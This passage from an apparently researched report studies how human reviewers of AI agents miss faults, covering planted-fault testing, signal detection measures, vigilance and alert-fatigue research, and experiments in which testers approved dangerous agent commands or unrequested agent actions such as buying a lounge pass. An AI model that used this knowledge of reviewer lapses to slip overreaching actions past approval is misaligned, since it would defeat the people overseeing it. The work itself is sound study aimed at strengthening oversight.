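A planted reply must never reach a customer. As a simple safeguard, the software can hold each reply after Marta approves it and replace any planted version with the sound original. For action approval, the team can change the wording of a permission request but leave the command itself unchanged, as Anthropic did in an experiment with dangerous commands. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which sends its own analysts mock criminal cases, also had to keep invented evidence out of national databases, so its staff limited some fingerprint searches to a local database (Hundl, Neuman and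 colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*).

The planted replies also have to look like all the others. In Houston, a quality division outside the laboratory sections made the mock cases, copied the police's usual packaging and wording, and sent them in through the police property room. Analysts recognised only 51 of the 973 cases it submitted between 2015 and 2018. Marta's planted replies should arrive through the normal queue, at random positions, with ordinary timestamps and a realistic claim. It is better not to ask the agent to write them. When Peh and colleagues instructed a model to state a falsehood about the test materials, it refused and sometimes explained why, which gave the test away. They now let the model reply normally, then insert the error with code.

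For every planted reply, the team records the type of fault, the time, Marta's decision and her reason. The team needs the reason because she might send a reply back for its tone without noticing the wrong deadline, which doesn't count as catching the fault. The astrophysics project had a language model read the reason for each rejection and check whether it named the planted defect. It also mixed its 65 defects with 69 harmless changes to measure false alarms. Marta's team can get a fair estimate of her false alarms with less work by having a colleague re-read everything she rejects and assuming that nearly all the other replies are sound.

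The last step is the debrief. Airport screeners get feedback immediately, but feedback on one reply might change how Marta reads the next, so a team that wants an undisturbed measurement could wait until the end of the week. The team should go through the faults she missed with her, because she may know of a rule change that makes a supposed fault correct. They should then remove the planted replies from the agent's error statistics and from any data used to train it.

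### Where planted faults mislead

Invented faults can look artificial. Buser and colleagues report that airport screeners in Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) judged about a third of projected threats unrealistic. Scores on these images still predicted results on the covert tests, so some artificiality is tolerable. It is more of a problem when it makes faults easy to spot, because Buser and colleagues found that scores distinguished reliably between screeners only when the average catch rate was below 90%.

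A good set of planted faults includes omissions as well as added errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in research papers, some by deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how the main outcome was calculated. For Marta, the equivalent would be a reply that omits the customer's right to appeal. A set containing only wrong numbers would not test whether she notices that omission.

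Reviewers can also learn the pattern of planted faults. If most are wrong deadlines, Marta will soon check deadlines first and amounts hastily, so her score will rise even as her checking gets worse. Mitchell and colleagues mention this danger as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. The airport kept about 1,000 threat images for each type of X-ray machine and replaced at least a tenth of them every year. A small team cannot match that, but it can add each month's real incidents to its stock of faults and retire those that reviewers have come to recognize.

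Planting faults also makes faults more common. If 2% of the agent's replies are faulty and the team plants faults in another 3%, Marta sees 2.5 times as many faults as before. People tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so her catch rate on planted faults probably overstates the share of real faults she would catch without the programme. This affects a comparison of her mornings with her afternoons less, if the team plants faults at the same rate in both.

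People who know they are being tested may take more care. *Blind testing in firearms* gives this as one reason declared tests may overstate forensic examiners' accuracy. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on declared ones.

Secrecy would avoid that problem but reduce trust. Mitchell and colleagues call such monitoring a form of workplace surveillance and warn that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers that planted faults exist and what the results are for, but not where the faults are. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that some items were planted. Reviewers also need a firm rule to treat every suspected fault as real, or someone will eventually see an alarming command,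 assume it is the weekly test and approve it.

Some faults are hard to plant. Langer and colleagues point out that definitions of fairness conflict, so there may be no agreed answer on whether an output is unfair. A wrong deadline is easy to score, but three managers might disagree about whether a refusal letter treats a customer fairly. A high catch rate for wrong deadlines is weak evidence of how a reviewer handles such a letter.

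### Re-reading a sample and tracing faults back

A second reader can instead re-check a random sample of cases Marta has already decided. This uses the agent's real faults at their real frequency and needs no deception. In its guidance *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations that use AI to document the sampling method, the sample size and the error rate they will tolerate. The second reader should not see Marta's decision before making their own. Houston's firearms section similarly hides the first examiner's notes and conclusions from the second.

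Missed faults are hard to measure because they are rare. If 20 of 1,000 replies are faulty and Marta stops 14 of them, the other six are scattered among more than 900 replies that she approved. Re-reading 200 of those would turn up one or two faults, too few to compare her mornings with her afternoons.

The second reader also misses faults. If a colleague with the same 70% catch rate re-read all the approved replies, she would find about four of the six faults Marta missed. The team would then count 18 faults and put Marta's catch rate at 14 of 18, or 78%. The overestimate is probably larger in practice, because the faults Marta missed are likely to be the hard ones.

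Tracing starts with a harm and works back to the approval. When a customer complains about a wrong deadline, the team looks up who approved the reply, when, and after how many other replies. No other method shows so clearly which misses have consequences. But complaints arrive months late, and only for faults that somebody noticed. A customer who receives too much money may never write in. Tracing also reveals almost nothing about false alarms, since nobody complains about a sound reply that Marta held back for an hour.

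Planted faults are the best of these methods for measuring a catch rate. Sampling helps check whether the planted faults resemble the agent's real mistakes, and tracing is a good way to find new faults to plant.

### Catching less or approving more

Suppose Marta catches 70% of planted faults in the mornings, with a false alarm rate of 5%. In the afternoons, she catches 50%, with a false alarm rate of 2%. The lower false alarm rate suggests that she misses more faults in the afternoons mainly because she is less willing to flag problems, rather than because she is worse at spotting them.

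Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, separates two possibilities. Imagine that every reply arouses some amount of suspicion in Marta. Faulty replies arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and she rejects whatever exceeds her personal cut-off. She can miss more faults because faulty and sound replies have come to look more alike to her, or because she has raised the cut-off. The theory has a measure for each:

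d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −(z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)) / 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Most spreadsheets have a function for it. d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the two groups of replies, and c is the position of the cut-off. When c is zero, the cut-off lies halfway between the groups. A positive c means that Marta leans towards approving.

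| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | z(catch rate) | z(false alarm rate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 70% | 5% | 0.524 | −1.645 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Afternoon | 50% | 2% | 0.000 | −2.054 | 2.05 | 1.03 |

Marta can still tell good replies from bad almost as well as she could in the morning (her d′ hardly changes), but she has become readier to approve them (her c nearly doubles). If she had kept her morning cut-off, the small fall in d′ would have lowered her catch rate only from 70% to about 68%, so almost all of the 20-point drop comes from the higher cut-off.

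If she had instead caught 50% of the bad replies with a 13% false alarm rate, her c would have stayed at 0.56, but her d′ would have fallen to 1.13, about half its morning value. She would then be confusing good and bad replies, and asking her to be stricter would mostly produce more false alarms.

The usual summary figures, such as overall accuracy, hide all this. If 2% of replies are faulty, Marta decides correctly on 94.5% of them in the morning and 97% in the afternoon. Her accuracy rises even though she misses more faults, because sound replies are so common that the drop in false alarms outweighs the extra misses. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found a similar shift in an experiment with 290 participants who judged word puzzles. Participants who received AI recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than those who worked alone, although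 overall accuracy did not differ significantly. A "hit" in that study was spotting a theme, so a lower c meant more readiness to say yes. Comparing values of c between studies therefore requires checking what each study counts as a hit.

A higher cut-off is not necessarily a mistake. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best one, which depends on how common faults are and on what each kind of error costs. Leaving out the benefits of correct decisions, it is:

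β = (share of sound items ÷ share of faulty items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

β is how many times likelier a reply's level of suspicion must be among faulty replies than among sound ones before Marta should reject it. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, the cut-off she actually uses corresponds to β = e^(d′ × c), which is about 3.4 in the morning and 8.2 in the afternoon. With 49 sound replies to every faulty one, her morning cut-off is the best choice if a miss costs about 15 times as much as a false alarm. Her afternoon one is best if it costs about 6 times as much. An insurer that loses far more from a wrong deadline than from fifteen needless corrections should want her to be stricter even in the morning.

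These figures do not show why she changed. She might be tired, hurrying to clear the queue, or reassured by the agent's good work that morning. The formulas also assume that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, which may be only roughly true for real replies.

### How many planted faults are enough

Marta's percentages are only useful if they come from enough planted faults. With 20 faults planted in the mornings and 20 in the afternoons, she would have caught 14 in the mornings and 10 in the afternoons. If her true catch rate had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. These results are compatible with anything from a 50-point fall in her afternoon catch rate to a 10-point rise.

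The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives the number needed in each condition:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p is their average. The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). Distinguishing catch rates of 70% and 50% takes about 93 planted faults in each condition, or 186 in total. Distinguishing 70% from 60% would take about 356 in each.

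If the team plants faults in 3% of replies, Marta will see between one and two planted faults each morning and as many each afternoon, so she would need about 14 weeks to see 93 in each condition. Eight reviewers together could reach that number in two weeks, but the result would describe the team as a whole. Because reviewers differ, the analysis should compare each person's afternoons with their own mornings. False alarms take less time to measure, because distinguishing a 5% rate from a 2% rate requires about 590 sound replies in each condition, and Marta handles that many in less than three weeks.

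The formula for d′ can also fail with small samples. If Marta catches 20 out of 20 faults, her catch rate is 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. Peh and colleagues use a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of faults, which gives 20.5 out of 21, or about 98%.

The planted faults must be equally hard in both conditions. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share of participants who dealt with the hidden defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. If the harder faults came up after lunch, they could produce Marta's whole decline. Giving each fault to half the team in the morning and the other half in the afternoon helps guard against this.

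Judging individuals takes even more data. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 planted threats per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They cite a recommendation of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. By the formula they used to predict reliability, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 planted threats per screener, and reaching 0.9 about 390. Marta would need more than six months to see 390 planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed planted errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Offering Marta a break after two misses in a row does little harm if the misses were bad luck, but two misses don't justify retraining, because a reviewer who catches 70% of planted errors will miss two in a row about one time in eleven.

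## What monitoring experiments show about time, load and stress

Marta missed more faults in the afternoons, but her catch rates could not show why. Experiments can help identify the cause by changing one condition at a time. Since the 1940s, psychologists have varied how long people keep watch, how many competing tasks they have and how reliable their automation is. Most of these experiments used instruments, radar-like displays or X-ray images, and some also measured how stressful the monitoring was.

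### Time on watch

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more the longer they watched. Mackworth reproduced the monotony of their work in a laboratory. Observers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and had to respond whenever it jumped two steps. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, the pointer moved once a second and made about 12 double jumps in half an hour, so fewer than one in a hundred movements required a response.

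*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 review chapter for the US National Research Council, reports that detection fell by about 10% over the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, then more slowly over the rest. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, the decrement was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15.

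Those times describe groups. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individuals rarely follow the smooth curve produced by averaging everyone's results. A manager therefore can't assume that a particular reviewer's attention will start to decline at minute 20.

Detection also depends heavily on the task. It gets worse when items arrive quickly, even if the share of signals among them stays the same. Results for complicated displays conflict. In one experiment with three displays, detection began to fall from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed plenty of signals throughout. A reviewer can therefore have a poor catch rate all day without showing a vigilance decrement.

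The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, because experimenters make people monitor something they do not care about. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars and people on military surveillance also detect less as time passes. They also mention a mammography study in which readers' ability to spot signs of cancer did not decline, and suggest that high stakes may have helped. But radar operators detected less over time even though the stakes were high, so high stakes alone are poor protection against the decrement.

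### How stressful monitoring is

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that watching a screen on which almost nothing happens is hard mental work and stressful. They supported this with three kinds of measurement. People who had just finished a watch reported a high workload on the NASA-TLX, the scale that Marta filled in. On questionnaires about their state of mind, they reported less engagement with the task and more distress than before they started, and the changes were larger when the task was harder. Researchers also used ultrasound and found that blood flowed to the brain more slowly as detection fell.

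These findings are good evidence that monitoring leads to stress, the first link in the chain. Grier et al. (2003) also interpret high workload scores as a sign that people miss signals because they run short of mental resources, rather than because they are under-stimulated. The scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because paying attention to something dull takes effort and a bored observer might also report a heavy workload.

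This research gives much less support to the second link, from stress to poorer scrutiny. A harder task will cause both more distress and more misses, so the two would rise together even if distress had no effect on detection.

### Competing tasks and steady automation

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants, typically after it has been reliable. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced it with 40 people and a simple flight simulator. Participants steered to keep a target centred and moved fuel between tanks while software monitored a set of gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the software missed a malfunction, participants had to catch it themselves.

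*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this kind with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. In the constant condition, the software caught 14 of them in every block for some participants and 9 for others. In the variable condition, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. A malfunction disappeared after ten seconds if nobody reacted to it.

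People in the variable condition were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions that the software missed. Those in the constant condition caught far fewer while the software was running. When the experimenters switched it off for the last 20 minutes, this group improved but still did worse than the variable group. In the 1993 experiments, the difference was large after about 20 minutes. It disappeared when watching the gauges was the only task, and people in both conditions then detected failures very efficiently.

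Steady automation was therefore harmful only when something else competed for attention. This resembles the developer's morning, when she reviewed the refund code while two other agents were running. It is less like Marta's day, because she only checks replies.

People whose software missed seven malfunctions in every block were not significantly better at catching them than people whose software missed two. The groups were small, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that reviewers will check a worse agent more carefully. They may get used to an agent that fails at a constant rate.

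Calling this "complacency" may be unfair to the participants. The experimenters had told them to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, but also to catch whatever the software missed, so participants who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions. A manager gives developers much the same instruction by asking them to ship features and supervise their agents on the side.

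Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that followed. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice alone does not cure it. They also discuss automation bias, in which people act on a system's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system did not point it out. This bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it. They explain both problems mainly by where people direct their attention, so on their account even a relaxed reviewer can be complacent.

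#### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) used Mackworth's findings in an argument about factories and cockpits. It argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly after about half an hour, and to take over when one occurs. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because the situation is unusual, but the operator has had little recent practice because the machine does the routine work.

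Bainbridge also argued that if a company uses a computer because it decides faster or considers more information than a person can, the person cannot check each decision by repeating the work. They can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Developers who review eleven changed files are often in this position. They can judge whether the refund code looks reasonable, but reproducing the agent's reasoning line by line would use up the time the agent saved.

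Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and add that people learning a new field may never acquire the skill, as with a junior developer who has only ever reviewed an agent's database code. However, Bainbridge's paper is an argument and does not show how quickly reviewers lose skill or how much practice would preserve it.

### Rare faults

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in images of overlapping objects, a little like X-rays of suitcases. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

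Professionals show the same effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped known breast cancers into the normal workload of screening radiologists, who missed 30% of them. In a test session where half the cases were cancers, radiologists missed 12%.

The main reason seems to be a change in how readily people report something. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe a 1969 experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun in which people looked for a slightly larger disk in a row of six. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. As it rose, people found more of the larger disks but also reported more that were not there. In the terms used for Marta's mornings and afternoons, people raise their cut-off when faults are rare. People who first trained with frequent signals also did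 better later, even after signals had become rare.

The effect implies that reviewers will catch a smaller share of faults as agents improve. If the miss rates from Wolfe's experiment applied to review, a reviewer checking 1,000 items would miss about 16 faults if the agent had made 100, and about 3 if it had made 10. The better agent would still be safer, but its reviewer would prevent about 7 faults instead of 84. A company that pays for careful review should know whether that review is preventing many faults or few.

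### Repeated warnings and alerts

Permission requests resemble security warnings more than radar signals because they arrive one at a time, require a click, and nearly always turn out to be harmless. Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated prompt or warning.

Anthony Vance, Jeffrey Jenkins and colleagues (2018) studied habituation in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They first showed people warnings over a five-day working week while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Attention to the warnings declined over the week but partly recovered overnight. In a second experiment, people installed apps on their own phones for three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions some apps requested. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

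Habituation can be confused with overwork, since a person who sees many alerts usually also has a lot of work. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, separated the two using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Ancker and colleagues found no evidence that workload itself made a difference.

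This result suggests that a reviewer could ignore requests because they are repeated, even if her total workload is moderate. However, it comes from records of how often doctors accepted reminders, rather than from an experiment, and the records don't show how often the doctors should have accepted them. A doctor who has already decided that a test is unsuitable for a patient, for example, has good reason to dismiss the third reminder to order it.

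False alarms give people another good reason to stop paying attention. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a 2007 paper on imperfect alerts, discusses the "cry-wolf effect", in which frequent false alarms lead people to ignore a warning system. It also notes that false alarms are hard to avoid when real hazards are rare. For example, suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's commands is dangerous, and a filter flags 95% of dangerous commands but also 5% of harmless ones. About 98 of every 100 commands the reviewer is asked to check will be harmless, so a reviewer who expects a harmless command will usually be right.

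### What changes when detection falls

A reviewer may miss a faulty item because she is less able to tell faulty items from sound ones (a lower d′), because she has a higher cut-off for flagging them, or because she has a lapse and is not attending to the item at all. Psychologists have argued since 1963 about which of these causes the vigilance decrement.

That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline in detections to a higher cut-off for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that observers became less able to tell signals from non-signals. By the 1990s the second view was gaining support. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 analysis by Judi See and colleagues, which combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that this ability declined in the great majority of conditions.

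Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged that conclusion in 2016 because false alarms are often so rare in these tasks that they can hardly become rarer. Suppose Marta wrongly rejects 1 sound reply in 1,000, then becomes more reluctant to reject replies and wrongly rejects 1 in 10,000. If she reads 500 sound replies in each period, she will probably have no false alarms in one or both of them. Her catch rate will visibly fall while her false alarm rate appears unchanged, so the formula will indicate that she has become worse at recognising faults, although she only raised her cut-off.

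To get around this, Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words and respond to the names of four-legged animals. Some of the other words named animals without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. When the researchers compared the targets with only these words, the loss of ability disappeared but the higher cut-off remained. In reply, Fraulini et al. (2017) defended the older account and disputed both the theory and the methods behind the challenge.

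#### Experiments that can detect lapses

A newer method can separate all three possibilities by varying how obvious the signals are. If people miss even the most obvious signals, their attention has lapsed. If they catch those but need a clearer signal than before to respond, their cut-off has risen. If their answers depend less sharply on how clear the signal is, they have become worse at telling signals from everything else.

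McCarley and Yamani (2021) tested 99 young adults in this way and found evidence of all three mechanisms, as reported in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*. An online replication by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, found strong evidence of lapses and a higher cut-off but only weak evidence of lost ability. In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023) reanalysed data from 553 people who did a different task and attributed the decrement to the cut-off and lapses. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, had the same result.

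The largest new experiment is *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026). Its 356 participants judged the distance between two small marks in flickering visual noise, 40 times a minute. The researchers chose conditions they expected to wear down people's ability to see the difference. They found strong evidence that participants adopted a higher cut-off for responding and had more lapses, and strong evidence against any loss of ability. They also traced an earlier report of lost ability to a flaw in its statistical model.

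Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers, but others have reached similar results, including Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), who used a different kind of task in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. By contrast, one experiment in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (August 2026) found a large drop in measured ability over 18 minutes among people who received no feedback. That experiment used a short task of the kind Thomson and colleagues criticised, so the drop may partly reflect scarce false alarms. Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses are artefacts, but think it would be wrong to dismiss them all.

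### Why people attend less or raise their cut-off

The most widely held explanation for the decline in performance is that monitoring uses up limited mental resources faster than people can restore them. Helton and Russell (2015) stress that these are specific resources for controlling thought and attention, not a general supply of willpower. Performance often declines more steeply on demanding tasks, and lack of sleep makes the decline worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which performance fell more when people had to remember both words and positions than when they had to remember only one. If this explanation is right, review should become less reliable as it becomes harder.

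Other psychologists blame monotony, arguing that people get bored and start thinking about something else. In some experiments, people did worse on an easy task than when they had two tasks at once, and they reported more wandering thoughts as time passed. Making the task more varied or engaging helped. These results are hard to explain if attention runs out, because a more engaging task would use up at least as much of it.

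Each explanation could be true of different jobs. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a study in which detection fell under both light and heavy mental load but stayed steady under moderate load, though another study did not reproduce this pattern. A third explanation, the resource-control account, is that the supply of attention stays constant but people gradually lose control over where it goes. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tested this idea in 2022 and found that control over attention declined during the task. However, Hemmerich and colleagues describe the association between this decline and the decline in vigilance as fairly small.

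Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, discuss recent experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced mind-wandering and the fall in performance. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* reports that expecting money can also reduce the fall in performance. People who can do better for a reward have not completely run out of attention. But rewards may work only for a short time, and Mackworth found no effect when he urged his observers to be especially attentive.

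A reviewer's cut-off could rise even if the reviewer isn't tired, bored or stressed. People often begin a session expecting more signals than there are, so they report too many. As they learn the true rate, they become more cautious, and their catches and false alarms both fall. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that supports this explanation.

The recent experiments therefore weaken the idea that stress causes missed faults by gradually reducing a reviewer's ability to recognise them. Stress could still cause missed faults through the other two changes. A worried reviewer may think about her job when she should be reading, and one under pressure to clear the queue may accept a doubtful reply as good enough. Lapses do not rule out exhaustion either, since those who believe that attention runs out expect exhausted people to have lapses.

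### What applies to reviewing agents' work

In most of these experiments, the signal was brief, such as a jump of a pointer or a slightly brighter flash of light, and anyone who looked away missed it. By contrast, a diff stays on the screen until the developer closes it, and a permission request stays open until she answers. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals remain visible. The vigilance decrement is therefore most relevant to people who watch an agent's actions scroll past live, and is a poor guide to how long someone can read code carefully.

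Reviewers can also often choose their own pace, which helps people keep up their performance. The advantage is smaller if a deadline sets the pace. Reviewers who choose their own pace can also rush, closing a diff after five seconds.

The judgements are also different. Teichner (1972) analysed 37 vigilance studies, all of which used simple signals. Anyone who looks at the dial at the right moment can recognise a double jump, but a developer can read a faulty refund rule three times with full attention and still think it is correct. According to Gaube and colleagues, effective error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work. Experiments with simple signals tell us much less about faults that people see but do not understand than about failures of attention.

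The findings about competing tasks, rare faults and repeated prompts apply better to agent review, because it involves all three. A developer who answers permission requests while reading another agent's code divides her attention, as the people in the flight simulator did. The requests she receives are as repetitive as phone warnings, and few of them are dangerous. The exact percentages will not transfer, so the share of ten-second gauge malfunctions that people caught can't be used to estimate the share of bad commands a reviewer would catch.

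The evidence on stress is the least transferable. Experimenters showed that monitoring is stressful mainly by asking people how they felt before and after a watch, and they studied what makes people miss signals mostly by changing the task. Hardly any made people more stressed while keeping the signals, pace and other duties the same. Long watches, divided attention, rare faults and repeated prompts can all make a reviewer miss more faults, and reviewers working under these conditions will often be stressed too. Stress and missed faults would therefore often occur together even if the stress caused none of the misses.

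## What studies of people reviewing agents' work show

Studies of people checking AI agents' output and requests are much newer than the monitoring experiments, and most date from 2026. Three experiments counted how many bad actions or defects people stopped. Surveys and interviews cover how demanding people find the work and why they check less than they could. Apart from the three-month study of university tutors, most of this research is about programmers.

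### Dangerous commands among harmless ones

Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts. To test how often people approve dangerous commands in these prompts, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

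Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

That decline, which looks like fatigue, explains few of the misses. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83 of every 100 dangerous commands. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as the early group, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and missed about 874 instead of 910. The decline therefore accounts for about 4% of the misses. It would matter more for people who answer prompts all day, but even at the 5% catch rate, about 83 of every 95 misses would also have happened early in a session.

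The decline has several possible causes. Testers may have grown tired, stopped noticing prompts that all looked alike, or learned from 50 harmless commands to expect another. The two groups may also have differed from the start. Anthropic doesn't say that it assigned session lengths at random, and people who click quickly probably get through more prompts than people who read them. If so, the late group contained more hasty testers, whose catch rate would have been low at any point. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results can't show whether any individual tester got worse over time.

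The article also gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so it's unclear whether they became worse at recognising danger or more reluctant to refuse. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless commands early on, the rate at which Anthropic's real users refuse prompts of any kind. With a catch rate of 17%, their d′ would be about 0.9. If they later refused only 0.5% of harmless commands, a catch rate of 5% would give the same d′, and only their cut-off for refusing would have risen. If they still refused 3%, their d′ would have dropped to about 0.2, meaning they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

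The testers were also working in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not harm their own projects. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The 13.6% may therefore underestimate how many commands people would catch on a system they care about.

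Anthropic published the result while announcing that an automated check, which caught 89% of the same commands, would become the default for most of its customers. A low human catch rate supports that decision. The outside vendor and large sample make the main figure more credible, but a replication by someone with no product to support would be valuable. The article reports no measure of stress, so the experiment can't show whether the testers who approved the command were under more strain than those who refused it.

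#### A higher catch rate in a short session

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, who did not work in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up in the evening. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to allow or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and wrongly denied 5.9% of those the tasks required. Pooled across people and actions, those rates give a d′ of about 1.8, a little below Marta's.

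The gap between 13.6% and 59.6% can't be attributed to any one difference between the experiments. Yan's participants made 18 decisions in about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, so they had little time to tire and plenty of practice at rejecting actions. Before starting, they had also judged examples of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, which may have alerted them to such actions. Recognizing that a lounge pass was not requested also takes no technical knowledge.

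Some of the "misses" probably reflected participants' preferences. When the agent offered to make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, 30 of the 34 participants allowed it. Only 7 allowed it to post publicly that the user was travelling. Counting every approval of an unrequested action as a fault would overstate how carelessly people review.

Another group set general rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. This group blocked fewer unwanted actions than the people who answered every prompt, and the two groups' effort ratings did not differ reliably. In a session this short, fewer prompts did not necessarily lead people to pay closer attention to those that remained.

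### Defects that pass the tests

Code review leaves more evidence of what a reviewer did than a click on "approve" does, and Dissanayake and colleagues used that evidence to work out where each check went wrong. The 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, failed the supplied tests in another, and had a silent defect that those tests didn't catch in the third. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

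In one task, the agent had to add up gym members' charges and subtract their refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the error, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it at once, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers on a sign-off form whether they are confident would have flagged few of these failures.

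Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was more informative, as long as each person's ratings were compared only with their own. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale in the task where they caught the defect. The ratings were little use for comparing one person with another, but a manager could learn something if Marta said she had checked less thoroughly than usual.

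The records of prompts, tests and edits also show how far participants got in the tasks where they failed to fix the defect.

| Where the review failed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required tests | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| The participant investigated a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
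| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

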